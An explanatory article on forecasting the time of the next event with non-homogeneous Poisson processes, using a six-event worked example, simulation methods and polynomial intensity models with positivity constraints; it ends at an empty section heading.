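# Forecasting when the next event will happen with non-homogeneous Poisson processes

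## Event times, rates and the Poisson process

A non-homogeneous Poisson process is a mathematical model of events that happen at random moments, at a rate that changes over time. It suits records that contain little more than dates, which people usually want to use to forecast the next event. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) applies the model to pipeline accidents. Houssou, Bovay and Robert (2019) apply it to fraud in *Adaptive Financial Fraud Detection in Imbalanced Data with Time-Varying Poisson Processes*. In *nhppp*, a paper on software for simulating these processes, Trikalinos and Sereda (2024) mention tumours appearing over a person's lifetime.

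The Poisson process is named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who derived the probability distribution behind it but never studied the process itself. Later researchers studied it to explain counts that arose in practice. They included Filip Lundberg, who worked on insurance claims in 1903, and A. K. Erlang, who worked on telephone calls in 1909.

Suppose six events were recorded in a twelve-month window, at months 2, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11.5, and we want to forecast the seventh. These invented events could be machine breakdowns or complaints to a town council; the arithmetic is the same. The forecast starts where the data stop, at the end of month 12, which statisticians call the forecast origin. Counting the first from the start of the window, the gaps are 2, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.5 months, and half a month has passed since the last event. The gaps seem to be getting shorter.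 The forecast depends a good deal on whether this is a trend or luck, and six events provide little evidence either way.

### Counting at a constant rate

A counting process N(t) is the running total of events up to and including time t. In the example, N(1) = 0, N(6) = 2 and N(12) = 6. The event times and the running total contain the same information, because the nth event has happened by time t exactly when N(t) is at least n. Random's *Non-homogeneous Poisson Processes*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, uses this equivalence to turn questions about when an event happens into questions about how many events have happened.

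The simplest random model of such a total is the homogeneous Poisson process, whose rate λ never changes. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, build it from the gaps. Each gap is an independent draw from the exponential distribution, so that

P(gap > t) = e^(−λt)

and the average gap is 1/λ. The number of events in an interval of length L then has a Poisson distribution with mean λL, which gives exactly n events the probability e^(−λL) (λL)^n / n!.

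Six events in twelve months give an estimated rate of 6/12 = 0.5 a month and an average gap of two months. Half of all gaps would be shorter than about 1.4 months, and 37% would be longer than two months.

Exponential gaps are memoryless: the time already spent waiting has no bearing on the time still to wait. The proof takes one line. Given that m months have passed without an event, the probability of waiting at least t more is

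P(gap > m + t) / P(gap > m) = e^(−λ(m+t)) / e^(−λm) = e^(−λt),

which is the probability for someone who has only just started waiting. So at month 12 the half month since the last event counts for nothing. With a constant rate of 0.5, the chance of getting through the next month without an event is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and it would have been 61% had the last event come an hour ago or in the spring.

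Memorylessness also makes Poisson events more clustered than most people expect. The invented events in the example are a little more evenly spaced than a Poisson process would usually make them. At this rate, 39% of gaps should be under one month, but none of the example's six gaps is that short. The probability of that happening is e^(−3), or about 5%.

### Letting the rate vary

In a non-homogeneous Poisson process a function of time takes the place of the constant. This function is the intensity, λ(t): the expected number of events per unit of time at time t. Adding it up over an interval gives the cumulative intensity,

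Λ(a, b) = ∫ₐᵇ λ(t) dt,

which is the expected number of events between a and b. On a graph, Λ is the area under the intensity curve.

The straight line λ(t) = 0.2 + 0.05t, chosen by hand for illustration, rises from 0.2 events a month to 0.8 at month 12. Its cumulative intensity over the whole window is 0.2 × 12 + 0.025 × 12² = 6, the same total as the constant rate, but with more of it late in the year.

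| Months | Events in the record | Expected, constant rate of 0.5 | Expected, λ(t) = 0.2 + 0.05t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 to 12 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |

The line follows the record more closely than the constant rate does, as expected, because it was drawn with the record in view. The evidence for it is still weak. Under a constant rate, each of the six events is equally likely to fall in either half of the year, and at least four of them land in the second half 34% of the time. That split alone is not enough reason to abandon the constant rate, but someone with other reasons to expect a rise could reasonably keep the line.

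An intensity curve by itself does not make a Poisson process. Two assumptions do that, and Random takes them as the definition:

- The number of events in any interval has a Poisson distribution with mean Λ for that interval.
- The numbers of events in intervals that do not overlap are independent of one another.

Under the Poisson assumption, the variance of a count equals its mean, so the expected count also determines the spread. For months 6 to 12, the hand-drawn line gives Λ = 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 2. The probability of exactly four events, the number in the record, is 20%. Under the constant rate, with a mean of 3, it is 17%. These probabilities are close, which is another sign of how little we can conclude from one short record.

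Independence is the more demanding assumption. It means that, given the intensity, a busy spring doesn't change how many events to expect in the autumn. Lindqvist, in *The trend-renewal process*, expresses this using the event rate conditional on past events, which for a non-homogeneous Poisson process is λ(t) whatever those events were. Reliability engineers call this property "minimal repair", meaning that a machine returned to service after a breakdown is as likely to fail as it was just before the breakdown.

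Trikalinos and Sereda call this independence from the past memorylessness too, which can mislead. Past events still have no influence, but the waiting time no longer has the same distribution at every starting point. With the hand-drawn line, the chance that the next month has no events is 80% at the start of the window and 44% at month 12. Independence holds for the process with its intensity given, but forecasters seldom know λ(t) and have to estimate it from past events, so they still need the record.

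### Probabilities, hazards and frequencies

An intensity is a rate of events per unit of time, though people often read it as a probability, which causes little error when the numbers are small. Random gives the relation between the two. Over a very short time h, the probability of one event is approximately λ(t)h, and the probability of two or more is negligible. At an intensity of 0.8 a month, the chance of an event on a given day is about 0.8/30, or 2.7%. Over a whole month at that intensity, the expected number of events is 0.8, but the probability of at least one is only 55%, because some months have more than one. The number also depends on the unit of time. The same intensity is 9.6 a year, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

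A hazard rate is similar to the rate of a repeating event, but it describes an event that can happen only once, such as the death of a patient or the failure of a part that won't be repaired. It is the rate at which the event happens among those that have not yet had it. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) distinguishes the two rates by what each gives when multiplied by a short time. For a repairable system, the product is the expected number of failures in that time, and for a non-repairable one, it is the probability that a unit still working will fail. *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards agency NIST, calls it incorrect to speak of hazard rates for repairable systems.

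The hazard and the intensity are easy to confuse because they are the same function for the wait until the first event of a non-homogeneous Poisson process. Once that event has happened, the hazard no longer applies, whereas the intensity continues and governs the second event and the third. The distinction also shows up in data. In a batch of ageing pumps that nobody replaces, the hazard of each surviving pump can rise while the number of failures per month falls, because few pumps are left.

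An observed frequency is the number of recorded events divided by the length of the record. In the example, six events in twelve months give a frequency of 0.5 a month, but the frequency over the last four months is 0.75. The observed frequency is a rough estimate of the intensity, which can't be observed directly. If the true rate were exactly 0.5 a month, the count over a year would have a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 events, so a year's observed frequency would typically be off by about 0.2 a month in either direction.

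That scatter would remain even if the forecaster knew the true intensity λ(t), which gives exact probabilities for the date of the next event but not the date itself. Yakovlev, in *Inter-arrival time distribution for the non-homogeneous Poisson process*, describes the process as one with a deterministic intensity function, and Houssou, Bovay and Robert use the same word. "Deterministic" here applies to the intensity curve, and the event times are still random. With Λ = 6 for the year, exactly six events occur in only 16% of years, three or fewer in 15%, and nine or more in another 15%.

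### Customers, aftershocks and buses

Textbooks often use customers arriving through a day as an example of a non-homogeneous Poisson process, and the example suits the model well. *Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, a page of an online probability course, describes a fast-food restaurant that is busier at lunchtime than at four in the afternoon. The arrival rate therefore isn't constant, but the other assumptions of a Poisson process can still hold. Independence is plausible because most customers decide to eat without consulting one another, and counts are close to Poisson when many people each have a small chance of turning up in a given minute.

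Real arrival data support this reasonably well. *Determining the optimal piecewise constant approximation for the Nonhomogeneous Poisson Process rate* (2021) divides the day at a hospital emergency department into hours and applies two tests to each, one of how the arrivals are distributed within the hour and one of whether the counts vary as Poisson counts should. Neither test rejected the Poisson hypothesis, in hours as different as 2 to 3 a.m. and 11 a.m. to noon. This is weak evidence for hours with few arrivals, because tests on small samples seldom reject any hypothesis.

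The counts are independent only given the intensity. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020), which studies a French call centre with two peaks a day, assumes that calls are independent of each other conditional on the arrival rate. The call centre's rate also shifts from one day to the next. If the forecaster doesn't know in the morning what sort of day it will be, a rush at nine is a sign of a rush at three, so the counts are not independent from the forecaster's point of view. Customers therefore meet both assumptions if the daily curve is known and they don't arrive in groups, such as a coach party of forty.

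Earthquakes do not occur independently of one another. The standard statistical model of earthquake clustering, ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), includes a continuous background of spontaneous earthquakes. *Finite-Horizon Triggering Cores of Earthquake Sequences* (2026) explains that every earthquake can also trigger aftershocks, which can trigger aftershocks of their own. The rate at any moment therefore depends on the complete history. A large earthquake on Monday raises the expected count for Tuesday, and counts over comparable weeks vary far more than Poisson counts would, with long quiet stretches and a few very crowded ones. A forecaster could draw a steep, decaying intensity curve through the aftershocks once the main earthquake had struck, but not the week before, when a forecast would have been useful.

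Seismologists partly get round this by using algorithms that thin an earthquake catalogue to one independent event per cluster, then treating the remaining events as Poisson. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) calls it a general assumption that these events are Poisson, and cites Luen and Stark, who found in 2012 that whether this holds depends on the thinning method, the catalogue, the range of magnitudes and the statistical test. Thinning also changes what is being forecast, because the resulting rate covers main shocks and leaves out the aftershocks people will also feel. Processes in which events raise the rate of further events are called self-exciting. Rizoiu and colleagues count them as a kind of non-homogeneous Poisson process, but the stricter usage excludes them because it requires a deterministic intensity.

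Bus arrivals depart from a Poisson process in the opposite direction, by being too regular. Jake VanderPlas tested them in *The Waiting Time Paradox, or, Why Is My Bus Always Late?* (2018), using arrival times for three Seattle lines at one downtown stop in the second quarter of 2016. If the buses had followed a Poisson process, a passenger arriving at a random time for a bus scheduled every ten minutes would have waited ten minutes on average. The actual average wait was only a minute or two more than half the scheduled interval. The gaps between buses had a bell-shaped distribution around the scheduled gap, whereas a Poisson process would have produced an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero.

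A Poisson process cannot reliably produce one bus at each scheduled time, even if its intensity λ(t) spikes at those times. If each spike has an area of 1, for one expected bus, the number of buses around each scheduled time still follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so no bus comes 37% of the time and two or more come 26% of the time. No choice of λ(t) can remove that variation while keeping an average of one bus.

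Bus arrivals are also not independent. Another bus is unlikely in the minute after one leaves, and operators try to keep it that way. *Computing Headway Bounds under Worst-Case Bunching in Fixed-Line Transit Systems* (2026), for example, describes holding early vehicles at intermediate stops. When buses bunch together despite this, the gap behind the bunch grows, so the irregularities also depend on one another. The time since the last bus therefore helps a passenger predict when the next will come, but a non-homogeneous Poisson process cannot use it.

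## How an intensity function gives a forecast of the next event

In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the time since the last event does not affect the chance of another, so a forecast needs only the intensity after the forecast origin. We assume for now that this intensity is known exactly, but the forecast is calculated in the same way from an estimate.

### From the intensity to the waiting time

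Write Λ(t) for the cumulative intensity from time 0 to time t. The expected number of events between t and t + s is then Λ(t+s) − Λ(t). The wait W from the forecast origin t is longer than s exactly when that interval contains no events. A Poisson count with mean m is zero with probability e^(−m), so

P(W > s) = exp(−[Λ(t+s) − Λ(t)]).

In *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, Lindqvist (2015) applies this argument to a machine whose failure intensity is 2t. The cumulative intensity is t², so the chance of no failure by time t is e^(−t²), and the time to the first failure has a Weibull distribution.

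In the running example, the hand-drawn line λ(t) = 0.2 + 0.05t is at 0.8 events a month at month 12. If it keeps rising at the same pace, the cumulative intensity over the next s months is 0.8s + 0.025s². Over the next month, that gives 0.825 expected events, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.825), or 56%.

Differentiating gives the probability density of the wait,

f(s) = λ(t+s) exp(−[Λ(t+s) − Λ(t)]).

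The exponential in the density is the probability that no event happens before s, and the intensity in front of it is the rate at which events happen at s. The density rises only while the slope of the intensity is greater than the square of the intensity. At month 12 the slope is 0.05 and the square is 0.64, so the density falls from the start, although the intensity is rising. The most likely time for the next event is therefore immediately, which is not very useful as a forecast.

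Quantiles are more useful. The wait that the next event has probability p of beating is the s that solves

Λ(t+s) − Λ(t) = ln(1/(1−p)).

The right-hand side is ln 2, or 0.693, for the median and ln 10, or 2.303, for the 90% point. With the straight line, the equation is quadratic and gives a median of 0.84 months and a 90% point of 2.66 months. For many other curves, no formula gives the solution. Bellomo, Ramaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Neural Point Processes via B-Splines*, find the median by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. This works because the cumulative intensity never decreases. Helmers and Mangku (2012), in *Predicting a cyclic Poisson process*, use the same equation to put an upper bound on the time of the next event when the intensity repeats in a cycle, and they suggest applying it to arrivals at a hospital emergency department.

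The mean wait is the area under the curve of P(W > s). *Kronecker-Structured Nonparametric Spatiotemporal Point Processes* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) computes this area numerically to forecast the next event. For the straight line, the mean wait is 1.17 months, well above the median, because a few long waits raise the mean.

A forecaster can avoid the integral by treating the intensity as constant, either at its current value of 0.8 or at its average over the twelve months, 0.5.

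| Forecast from month 12 | Rising line | Frozen at 0.8 | Twelve-month average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait (months) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Mean wait (months) | 1.17 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 90% point (months) | 2.66 | 2.88 | 4.61 |
| Chance of an event within a month | 56% | 55% | 39% |

Holding the rate fixed at 0.8 changes the median wait by less than a day, because the rate would otherwise rise only to 0.84 during a typical wait. Using the average rate changes the median by more than two weeks, because the average gives the quiet first months as much weight as the busy last ones. This larger difference depends entirely on the upward slope, which is weakly supported.

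*Modeling the Arrival Time of Information-Bearing Events in Natural Language* (2026) uses another shortcut for its conventional models, replacing the integral with the elapsed time multiplied by the intensity. The result is exact if the intensity stays constant during the wait.

The forecast also depends on the time from which the wait is measured. Forecasters often start from the last event, as Bellomo and colleagues do, and that is right if they make the forecast at the moment of that event. In the example, the last event came at month 11.5, and a median calculated from there falls at month 12.37. By month 12 that median is out of date, because the calculation includes a 33% chance of an event between months 11.5 and 12, and the forecaster already knows that none came. Starting from month 12 puts the median at month 12.84.

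Even with a constant rate, a histogram of past gaps cannot replace this calculation. Yakovlev derives the distribution of all the gaps completed within a window of fixed length and finds that short gaps are overrepresented, because a long gap is more likely to run past the end of the window. With a constant rate of 0.5 events per month and a twelve-month window, his formula gives an average completed gap of 1.67 months, while the average wait from any given moment is 2 months.

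### The second event, the third and later ones

The kth event after the origin takes longer than s exactly when fewer than k events happen in that time. If m is the cumulative intensity from t to t + s, then

P(W_k > s) = e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!),

and the density of W_k is λ(t+s) m^(k−1) e^(−m) / (k−1)!. Setting k = 1 gives the formulas for the next event.

With the rising line, m is 2.625 over the next three months. The chance of at least one event in that time is 93%, of at least two 74%, and of at least three 49%. The median waits for the first three events are 0.84, 1.98 and 3.05 months. Doubling the first median gives a date that is too early for the second event, even though the rate is rising, because two short waits in a row are less common than one.

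### Measuring time in expected events

Apart from the factor λ in the densities, all these formulas depend on time only through Λ(t), the number of events expected by time t. This suggests measuring time by Λ(t) instead of by the calendar. On this time scale, the events of any non-homogeneous Poisson process form a homogeneous one with rate 1, because they have the two properties that define such a process. The number of events between u and v on the new scale is the number between the two corresponding dates, which is Poisson with mean v − u, and counts over non-overlapping intervals remain independent.

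*Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) describes the effect as stretching time when the intensity is high and compressing it when the intensity is low, so that crowded events move apart and sparse ones move together. The hand-drawn line does this to the six events of the example:

| Event at month | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
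| Reading on the clock Λ | 0.50 | 1.63 | 2.63 | 3.83 | 4.50 | 5.61 |
| Gap on the clock | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.11 |

After the time change, the gaps no longer shorten towards the end of the year. If the line were the true intensity, they would be independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so statisticians also use the time change to check fitted models.

At month 12, the clock reads 6.00. The wait for the next event, measured on this clock, is exponential with mean 1, so its median is 0.69 and the median reading at the next event is 6.69. The clock reaches 6.69 at month 12.84, which is the median forecast for the next event.

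The result extends beyond Poisson processes to intensities that respond to past events, provided that the clock includes those responses. *A characterisation of the reconstructed birth-death process through time rescaling* (2019) credits the general theorem to Meyer in 1971 and Papangelou in 1972. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) lists the conditions: the intensity is always positive, its integral up to any date is finite, and the integral grows without limit. In the Poisson case, a zero intensity causes little trouble. While a shop is shut, for example, the clock stops and no events happen, and Trikalinos and Sereda note that a simulation can skip the interval. If the integral stops growing for good, the clock ends at a finite reading, and *A test for dependence between two point processes on the real line* (2014) describes what remains as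 a rate-1 process that stops there.

### Simulating future events

Formulas are enough to forecast the date of the kth event, but many practical questions are about the effects of those events. *Simulation Methods for Poisson Processes in Nonstationary Systems* (Lewis and Shedler, 1978) mentions the queue at a toll booth at peak traffic, and the chance that an intensive care unit has a free bed when patients arrive from the afternoon's operations. Exact answers to such questions are hard to derive, so analysts simulate many possible futures and count how often each outcome occurs.

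A simulation that draws each gap between events from an exponential distribution, using the intensity at the start of the gap as the rate, gives wrong answers because it ignores every change in the intensity before the next event. Suppose a restaurant expects 0.1 customers an hour at 4 a.m. The average gap drawn at that rate is ten hours, so the next simulated customer would arrive, on average, at 2 p.m., and many runs would have no customers during the lunchtime rush.

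Pearson's *Nonstationary Poisson Processes* (2006), a set of teaching slides, calls this "inertia error" and demonstrates it with a rate of 1 until time 15, 2 until time 35, and 1 until time 50. Over 10,000 runs, the faulty method produced too few events just after the rate rose and too many just after it fell. At time 14.5, for example, the method draws a gap with a mean of 1, but the correct mean is 0.70 because the rate is about to double. The error is small when the intensity changes slowly, as it does in the hand-drawn line, and the frozen-rate column of the forecast table shows this.

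Inversion avoids the error by drawing the gap on the clock Λ and converting it back into calendar time:

1. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and set E = −ln U, which gives an exponential draw with mean 1.
2. Find the wait s over which the cumulative intensity from the current time equals E.
3. Record an event after that wait, and repeat from there if later events matter.

For a straight line with current intensity λ₀ and slope b, Pearson gives the solution of step 2 in the form

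s = 2E / (λ₀ + √(λ₀² + 2bE)),

which also works when the slope is zero. From month 12, λ₀ is 0.8 and b is 0.05. A draw of U = 0.3 gives E = 1.20 and a wait of 1.44 months, so the first simulated event falls at month 13.44. The intensity there is 0.872, and a second draw of U = 0.8 puts the next event at month 13.69. If no formula exists, the software of Trikalinos and Sereda solves step 2 numerically, which takes longer.

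Thinning needs no integral. *Simulation of nonhomogeneous poisson processes by thinning* (Lewis and Shedler, 1979) describes a method that generates too many events and deletes some. The simplest version uses a constant ceiling λ_max that the intensity never exceeds over the period of interest. It generates candidate events at that constant rate and keeps a candidate at time u with probability λ(u)/λ_max. Near time u, the remaining events therefore arrive at the rate λ_max × λ(u)/λ_max = λ(u). To simulate only the next event, the program stops at the first candidate it keeps. After a rejection, it must continue from the rejected candidate's time, because restarting from the origin would make the wait too short.

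The hand-drawn line keeps rising, so no ceiling holds forever, but the line never exceeds 1.4 over months 12 to 24. A ceiling of 1.4 produces 16.8 candidates on average over those months, and 13.2 of them (79%) are kept. A looser ceiling leads to more rejected candidates. Trikalinos and Sereda tried an intensity that oscillates with growing peaks. They kept 21% of the candidates with a constant ceiling and 72% with a ceiling of twenty steps that followed the intensity closely.

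Another way to simulate all the events in a window is to draw the total number from a Poisson distribution, scatter that many points independently with density proportional to λ, and sort them. Lewis and Shedler found this generally faster than inversion, though it needs more computer memory. It does unnecessary work if only the next event matters.

### When the next event may never come

The rising line makes another event certain, because the expected number of future events is infinite. An intensity that dies away may not. Suppose that something changed at month 12, such as a repair to the machine, and that the intensity from then on is 0.5e^(−0.25s), which starts at 0.5 a month and decays at a rate of 0.25 a month. The cumulative intensity over the next s months is

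2(1 − e^(−0.25s)),

which approaches 2 and never exceeds it. The chance that no further event ever happens is therefore e^(−2), or 13.5%.

This changes the usual summaries. The median wait is 1.70 months, but there is no 90% point, because reaching it requires a cumulative intensity of 2.303 and the total is only 2. The mean wait is infinite because there is a 13.5% chance that the event never happens. Given that the event happens, the mean wait is 2.3 months. Lewis and Shedler warn that simulations must also allow for infinite waits. In this example, inversion produces no event whenever the draw E is greater than 2. The faulty method based on the current rate always produces another event, so it leaves out this possibility.

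A falling intensity doesn't by itself mean that events can run out. Yakovlev's simulations include the curve c/(1+t). If the intensity from month 12 is 0.5/(1+s), it also starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero, but the expected number of future events is 0.5 ln(1+s), which grows without limit, so the next event is certain to come. The median wait is 3 months and the 90% point is 99 months. The mean wait is also infinite here, because the chance of still waiting shrinks so slowly. Whether the event may never come therefore has to be judged from the limit of Λ rather than from an infinite mean.

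Researchers who study software failures have disagreed about whether to accept forecasts of this kind. Many of their models assume a finite expected number of faults, which testing gradually reduces. In *On a method for mending time to failure distributions*, Grottke and Trivedi (2005) point out that all such Poisson models leave some chance that the next failure never comes, which they call "too good to be true" for most software, even after testing. They instead assume that at least one fault always remains. In the decaying example, that means discarding the 13.5% chance that no event comes and rescaling the remaining probabilities, which gives the mean of 2.3 months.

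Inoue and Yamada, in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, apply the remedy to a record of 39 faults in 21 days of testing. On the last day, they estimate a mean time to the next failure of 1.73 days. A common substitute, which divides the elapsed time by the expected number of faults so far, gives 0.54 days. Like the twelve-month average in the example, the substitute averages over earlier data, but here faults were more frequent early on, so it makes the wait look too short.

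This remedy assumes that another event will happen. That is reasonable for a large program, which almost certainly contains another bug. It is less suitable for a machine whose faulty part has just been replaced, because the owner may most want to know the chance that the breakdowns are over, and the assumption sets that chance to zero.

### Choosing what to report

A median is easy to understand and works well when the aim is to keep the average error in the forecast date small. Bellomo and colleagues score their medians by this average, the mean absolute error, which is large even for a perfect model. For events at a constant rate of 1, the smallest expected error is ln 2, or 0.693, the same as the median itself. On a simulated series of this kind, their neural network scored 0.692 and an earlier network 0.696, so neither had any real room for improvement. Reporting a median of 0.84 months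 alone suggests far more precision than the process allows.

The central 80% interval for the next event corrects that impression, since with the rising line it runs from 0.13 to 2.66 months, or from 4 to 81 days. A real forecast would need an even wider interval to allow for uncertainty about the intensity. Although such a wide interval may not look useful, its upper end alone may be enough for someone who wants to know how long a gap without events must last before it becomes surprising.

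The probability of an event by a given date is often the best choice, because it fits the decisions people make. If a spare part takes a month to arrive, the machine's owner needs to know the chance that the machine breaks down within the month. This probability also exists for every intensity, even when the waiting time has no mean or 90% point.

| Chance of an event by the end of | Rising line | Constant 0.5 | Decaying from 0.5 |
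|---|---|---|---|
| Month 13 | 56% | 39% | 36% |
| Month 14 | 82% | 63% | 54% |
| Month 15 | 93% | 78% | 65% |
| Month 24 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 85% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The dates should be no closer together than the decision requires. *Edge Selection for the Effective use of Piecewise-Constant Distributions as Neural Network* (2025) gives the example of a taxi company predicting pickups, where precision beyond a certain number of seconds or minutes has little value. The paper therefore suggests that probabilities for intervals suit such forecasts better than a density does. For the owner waiting on a spare part, weekly probabilities would probably be precise enough.

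## Polynomial forms for the intensity

So far the rising intensity has been a line drawn by hand. To fit a curve to the data instead, a forecaster needs a formula with a few adjustable coefficients. Polynomials in time are a common choice because they are flexible and easy to integrate. The choice of formula affects the forecast more than the fit. Very different formulas can fit the six events of the example about equally well up to month 12 but give forecasts for the following year that differ by a factor of three.

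### Direct polynomials

A direct polynomial sets the intensity equal to a polynomial,

λ(t) = a + bt + ct² + …,

and its cumulative intensity is another polynomial,

Λ(t) = at + bt²/2 + ct³/3 + ….

A polynomial intensity can be integrated exactly, so the forecast formulas need no numerical integration. However, a polynomial can fall below zero, and a negative rate leads to impossible probabilities. For example, the line λ(t) = 1 − t/12 falls from one event a month to zero at month 12. Its integral over the following month is −1/24, which gives a probability of e^(1/24), or 104%, that no event occurs in that month.

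Houssou, Bovay and Robert dealt with this in *Adaptive Financial Fraud Detection in Imbalanced Data with Time-Varying Poisson Processes* by restricting the coefficients. For a quadratic intensity and data that end at time T, they require

a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and b + a/T ≥ 0.

These conditions do keep the rate from going negative between 0 and T. The third one means that b is at least −a/T, so at any time t in the window

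a + bt + ct² ≥ a(1 − t/T) + ct² ≥ 0.

The conditions also exclude many quadratics that are never negative on the window. The rule c ≥ 0 excludes every curve that rises and then falls, such as λ(t) = t(12 − t)/48, which starts at zero, peaks at 0.75 in month 6 and returns to zero at month 12. Deep valleys are also excluded, because the inequality above keeps the rate halfway through the window at half its starting value or more. For example, (t − 6)²/24 is never negative but fails the third condition. As T grows, that condition approaches b ≥ 0, which leaves only rates that never fall. This is awkward for modeling fraud, because the rate rises during a burst of fraud and falls once the bank stops it.

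The conditions apply only up to T, which is a worse problem for forecasting because the paper uses the fitted intensity to judge the next transaction, which comes after T. The line 1 − t/12, which gave a probability of 104%, meets all three conditions for T = 12 but is negative after that. A small positive c only delays the change of sign. With 0.0001t² added, the rate turns negative about five days into month 13.

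### An exact condition for positivity

A linear intensity is positive throughout an interval if it is positive at both ends. A polynomial of higher degree can be positive at both ends and negative in between, and checking a grid of dates can miss the negative values. For example, with t in months, the quadratic (t − 5.5)² − 0.2 is positive at the end of every month but negative in the middle of the sixth.

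Papp and Alizadeh (2012), in *Shape constrained estimation using nonnegative splines*, give an exact condition, which they credit to Karlin and Studden's work of 1966. A polynomial is nonnegative on the whole of [0, T] if and only if it has the form

λ(t) = S₁(t) + t(T − t) S₂(t) for an even degree, or

λ(t) = t S₁(t) + (T − t) S₂(t) for an odd degree,

where S₁ and S₂ are sums of squares of polynomials and no term has a higher degree than λ itself. One direction is easy, because t and T − t are both nonnegative inside the interval. The theorem supplies the other direction, that every nonnegative polynomial has such a form. The hump t(12 − t)/48 consists entirely of the second term of the even form, and the valley (t − 6)²/24 entirely of the first.

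For a quadratic, the condition comes down to three inequalities: a ≥ 0, λ(T) ≥ 0, and

m = a + bT/2 + √(a λ(T)) ≥ 0.

They are sufficient because

T² λ(t) = (√a (T − t) − √λ(T) t)² + 2m t(T − t).

If m is negative, the rate drops below zero at or very near the time when the square is zero. The hump has m = 1.5 and passes easily. The valley has m = 0 and only just passes, because its rate reaches zero at month 6.

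Fitting polynomials of higher degree requires software. A sum of squares of degree 2k can be written as Σ xᵢⱼ t^(i+j), where i and j run from 0 to k and the numbers xᵢⱼ form a positive semidefinite matrix, the matrix counterpart of a nonnegative number. The coefficients of λ are linear in these entries, so fitting a nonnegative polynomial becomes a semidefinite programming problem over two such matrices. For the usual fitting criteria the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Quadratics and cubics need matrices no larger than 2 × 2, which are positive semidefinite when the diagonal entries are nonnegative and their product is at least the square of the off-diagonal entry.

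Statisticians were slow to adopt this. Papp and Alizadeh quote a 1990 textbook that called the nonnegativity constraint "in general, impossible to enforce" for continuous densities that are not piecewise linear. Many methods settled for conditions that are sufficient but too strict, typically nonnegative weights on a set of nonnegative building blocks. The choice of blocks matters a great deal. Nonnegative weights on 1, t and t² allow only rates that never fall. Nonnegative weights on the Bernstein polynomials, which are multiples of the products tⁱ(T − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, are far less restrictive. For a quadratic they require

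a ≥ 0, λ(T) ≥ 0 and a + bT/2 ≥ 0,

which is the exact condition without the square root. This rule is no harder to compute than the one in the fraud paper. It admits every curve which that rule admits, and humps too, though the deepest valleys still fail.

Using Bernstein weights appears to lose little accuracy. Papp and Alizadeh compared them with the exact method on six probability densities, fitting splines to 100 random samples of 100 points from each. Most of the differences in error were insignificant, but the exact method did better on the two least smooth densities.

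Either condition also covers the forecast if T, the end of the data, is replaced by H, the last date of interest. For a line, the requirement becomes a + bH ≥ 0. If H is month 24, a falling line must then still be at least half its starting rate at month 12, whatever the data suggest. Two forecasters with the same data can therefore get different rates for next week because one of them also wants a forecast for next year. If H is extended indefinitely, a quadratic must have a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and b ≥ −2√(ac), which again excludes humps.

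All this is manageable because time has one dimension. In *Multivariate Arrival Rate Estimation by Sum-of-Squares Polynomial Splines and Decomposition*, Papp and Alizadeh also estimated accident rates on the New Jersey Turnpike by both time and milepost. Deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is nonnegative on a box is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore used sufficient conditions for nonnegativity.

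### Exponential polynomials

The other way to secure positivity is to put the polynomial in an exponent:

λ(t) = exp(α₀ + α₁t + α₂t² + …).

This intensity is positive at every date, whatever the coefficients. The coefficients now describe proportional change. With α₁ = 0.1 and no higher terms, the intensity grows by 10.5% a month.

The cumulative intensity is less convenient. For degree one,

Λ(t) = e^(α₀) (e^(α₁t) − 1)/α₁.

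For degree two with a negative α₂, Λ is a multiple of the difference between two values of the normal distribution function, which any statistics package can compute. From degree three on, the integral generally has to be computed numerically. Papp and Alizadeh point to another drawback, which is that simple conditions on λ become awkward conditions on the exponent. For instance, fixing the expected number of events in a year gives a linear equation in the coefficients of a direct polynomial, but a nonlinear equation in the coefficients of the exponent. The rate also can't be exactly zero, so a shop that shuts overnight needs separate treatment.

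Lewis and Shedler used this family in *Statistical Analysis of Non-Stationary Series of Events in a Data Base System* (1976), with data from a computer that tracked a production line. Their later review, *Analysis and Modelling of Point Processes in Computer Systems* (1977), describes the record as six whole days, typically with about 25,000 transactions each, which built up through the working day and declined in the evening. The Poisson assumption was reasonable in busy periods, but transactions were more clustered in quiet ones. Lewis and Shedler had expected some clustering because a user who signs on sends a series of transactions. When many users are active, these series overlap so much that the total is hard to distinguish from a Poisson process. The problem in quiet periods was dependence between events, so a better intensity curve would not have fixed it.

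A polynomial of degree n has at most n − 1 turning points, whether it is the intensity itself or the exponent. An intensity that peaks once a day has five peaks and four troughs over five days, so a single polynomial needs at least degree ten to follow it. Funaki and Matoba (1999), in *Piecewise Pseudo Estimation for NHPP Using Data in the Adjacent Intervals*, raise the same problem with exponential polynomials, which need higher-order terms when a process has several kinds of cycle.

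### Abrupt changes and cycles

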